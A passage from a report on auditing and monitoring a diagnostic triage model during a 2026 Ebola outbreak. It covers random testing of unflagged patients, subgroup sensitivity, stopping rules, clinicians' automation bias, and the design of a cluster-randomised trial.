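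The team has to choose the sample by chance, for instance by taking every tenth unflagged patient. If nurses pick people who look ill, they will find more infections than a random sample would, and multiplying by ten will overestimate how many infections the tool missed. Nurses should still be able to order a test for anyone who worries them, but the team should count those results separately.

An audit may find no infections among the unflagged patients it tests. If 1% of unflagged patients were infected, 300 random tests would all be negative only about 5% of the time (0.99 multiplied by itself 300 times). So if none of 300 is infected, the true rate is probably below 1%. The general shortcut for this upper limit is to divide three by the number tested. Staff can compare the limit with their threshold for isolation to judge whether it is safe to act on a low score. If the threshold is 5%,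 60 negative tests could be enough. Where infection is rare, however, sensitivity remains uncertain even when every test is negative, as with the green lights on the armband that FDA authorised.

### What the audit costs

allAfrica's *Congo-Kinshasa* (2026) reported that two laboratories in the Democratic Republic of the Congo could process nearly 1,000 samples a day in June 2026. An audit of 300 patients would have taken about a third of one day's capacity. The laboratories could have handled one such audit for the whole response, but not one for every treatment centre every week. A centre running out of reagents may also feel it can't spare any tests.

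In the example, 60 tests would confirm about 24 infections and clear 36 people if used on flagged patients, but would find four infections if used for the audit. The audit can still be worthwhile if staff isolate flagged patients anyway, because the 24 are then already away from the general ward, and a late result mainly delays their treatment and the tracing of their contacts. Without the audit, the four would be in a general ward or at home, infecting others. The strongest argument against the audit is that the 36 uninfected people have to spend longer beside Ebola patients if the isolation ward is shared. A centre with a shared ward could reasonably audit fewer patients, perhaps one in 20, and accumulate results over several weeks.

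Laboratories could also mix samples from five unflagged patients and test the mixture, retesting the patients individually only if it is positive. If 1% of unflagged patients are infected, checking 300 of them this way would take about 75 tests. Laboratories would first have to check that mixing does not dilute the virus too much for the test to detect.

Follow-up costs even less, because a health worker can phone or visit each released patient after one to three days and test only those who are no better. Centres should do this even without an audit, since a repeat test at that stage can find infections that an early sample missed. Follow-up can't replace random testing, because the people hardest to reach may be those who are sickest or most afraid of the treatment centre. A centre should also compare its list of released patients with the names of people confirmed to have died of Ebola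 at home. WHO notes that young children account for many of the deaths outside treatment centres. Some of the people who died outside the centres had probably never reached triage, so even a perfect audit would leave them out.

### Patients for whom the tool works less well

A tool with an acceptable average error rate can still often miss patients in a particular group. The language model that Heerschap and colleagues tested underestimated the urgency of 13% of emergency patients overall, but 26% of those with sudden neurological problems.

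Soltan and colleagues checked CURIAL for this kind of difference. In the 2020 study, the model misclassified 9% of white British patients and 11% of those from ethnic minorities, 11% of men and 8% of women, and about the same share of people over and under 60. None of the differences was statistically significant. But these rates combine misses with false alarms, and because only about 3% of the patients were infected, nearly all the errors were probably false alarms. The model could have missed twice as many infections in one group as in another without changing these rates much. The 2022 study is more reassuring because the researchers compared sensitivity by severity and found it similar in patients who went home and those admitted to ordinary wards.

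An Ebola team should compare the tool's sensitivity across groups defined by at least three characteristics: age, time since symptoms began, and pregnancy. Age matters because young children can't describe their symptoms or contacts. Time matters because Ardiet's score placed a far larger share of infected patients in its lowest range when they arrived early in their illness than when they arrived later. Pregnancy matters because a model may learn to count vaginal bleeding as evidence against Ebola. It was strong evidence against Ebola in Beni, presumably because many women came with complications of pregnancy. A model that learned this could clear a pregnant woman who is bleeding because she has Ebola.

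Small numbers make these checks difficult. If a tool catches 18 of 20 infected pregnant women, its true sensitivity for them could be anywhere from 70% to 97%. A team can learn more from the same number of tests by auditing a larger share of unflagged patients in the groups it worries about, such as one in three pregnant women and one in 20 others, and weighting the results to account for the different sampling rates. Until there is enough evidence about a group, it is safest for the tool to return "uncertain" for patients in that group.

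### When to stop

The team should set the stopping rules before the first live score, when nobody yet has a reason to defend the tool. If the claimed sensitivity is 90%, withdrawing the tool if it misses 17 of 100 infected patients is a sound final check, but a very bad tool could do a lot of damage before the hundredth patient. Staff could also pause the tool if it misses seven or more of the first 25 infected patients. This earlier check has about a 1% chance of needlessly pausing a tool whose true sensitivity is 90%, and about a 93% chance of catching one whose true sensitivity is 60%. At 75% the chance is only 44%, so the later check is still necessary.

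Both rules assume that every patient gets a confirmatory test. If staff test only a sample of unflagged patients, each infection they find represents several others among the untested. A simpler rule in that case is to pause the tool if the infection rate among unflagged patients rises above the threshold for isolation.

Some warning signs need no test results. If a tool usually flags 30 of 100 patients a day and then flags 50, either the patients have changed or staff are recording them differently. Such a jump should return the tool to silent running, as should a new case definition or a software update. The plan also needs an end date, because permission to use the tool is provisional.

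### When staff trust the score too much or too little

Running a tool silently can't show whether people will follow a wrong score, and experiments suggest that many will. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases and optional advice from a language model. For half of the doctors, the advice on three cases contained deliberate errors. Those given the flawed advice scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for the others, although all 44 had completed a 20-hour course on using AI critically.

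Showing clinicians the model's reasons may not help them much in catching its errors. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour and colleagues, 2023) found that US clinicians' accuracy on written cases fell from 73% to about 62% when they saw predictions from a deliberately biased model. Adding images of what the model had relied on made no significant difference. Neither experiment involved real patients or an outbreak, where a tired nurse with a long queue might rely on a score even more.

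Staff can also ignore a correct score. In the Oxford pilot, CURIAL-Rapide flagged 59 patients who had PCR results, and seven of them were infected. A doctor who had seen those flags would have met about seven false alarms for each real case, and might well have stopped paying attention. In a 2006 review, van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of drug-safety warnings in hospital software, often with good reason.

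Either habit wastes the benefit of two assessments. Suppose nurses catch 89% of infected patients, as in Port Loko, a tool catches 90%, and their errors are independent. If nurses simply adopt the tool's answer, they miss 10 of 100 infected patients. If they ignore it, they miss 11. If they isolate anyone flagged by either the nurse or the tool, they miss about one, but they also isolate roughly half of uninfected patients. In practice the gain would be smaller, because nurses and tools both tend to miss patients who come early or hide a contact.

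The best safeguard is to have nurses record their own judgement before they see the tool's score, and then record the final decision. This takes a few seconds and lets the team measure how often staff over-rely on the tool when it wrongly clears a patient, and how often they ignore a correct flag. The first is the share released among infected patients whom the nurse suspected but the tool cleared. The second is the share released among infected patients whom the tool flagged but the nurse did not suspect.

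### What would settle whether using a tool helps

Nobody appears to have compared patients triaged with and without a diagnostic model during an outbreak. A trial would need to randomise whole treatment centres, because a wrongly released patient can infect people who were never scored, and because nurses who have used the score will remember its questions when they assess patients without it. All the centres would run the tool, but staff would see the results in only half of them. Every patient in both groups would eventually need a PCR test, or at least an equal chance of being randomly selected for one.

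The easiest outcome to measure is the share of infected patients isolated on arrival. A trial would need about 200 infected patients in each group to detect an increase from 80% to 90%, and perhaps several times that number to allow for differences between centres. It would also have to count the hours uninfected people spend in isolation, since a tool could reach 90% by isolating almost everyone.

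Better placement should reduce infections, but that is harder to show. If 2% of uninfected suspects normally catch Ebola while waiting, showing that a tool halves the rate would take about 2,300 uninfected people in each group, again before allowing for differences between centres. Staff would have to follow up all of them for the three weeks that Ebola can take to appear. The 2026 epidemic is large enough for such a trial, and trials can start quickly. A study of treatments for Bundibugyo disease began enrolling patients on 2 July, according to WHO's *Patient enrolment begins in a scientific trial* (2026), less than seven weeks after WHO declared an international emergency. A triage trial could share that study's staff and laboratory results, and could begin with the silent run that any careful centre would need.
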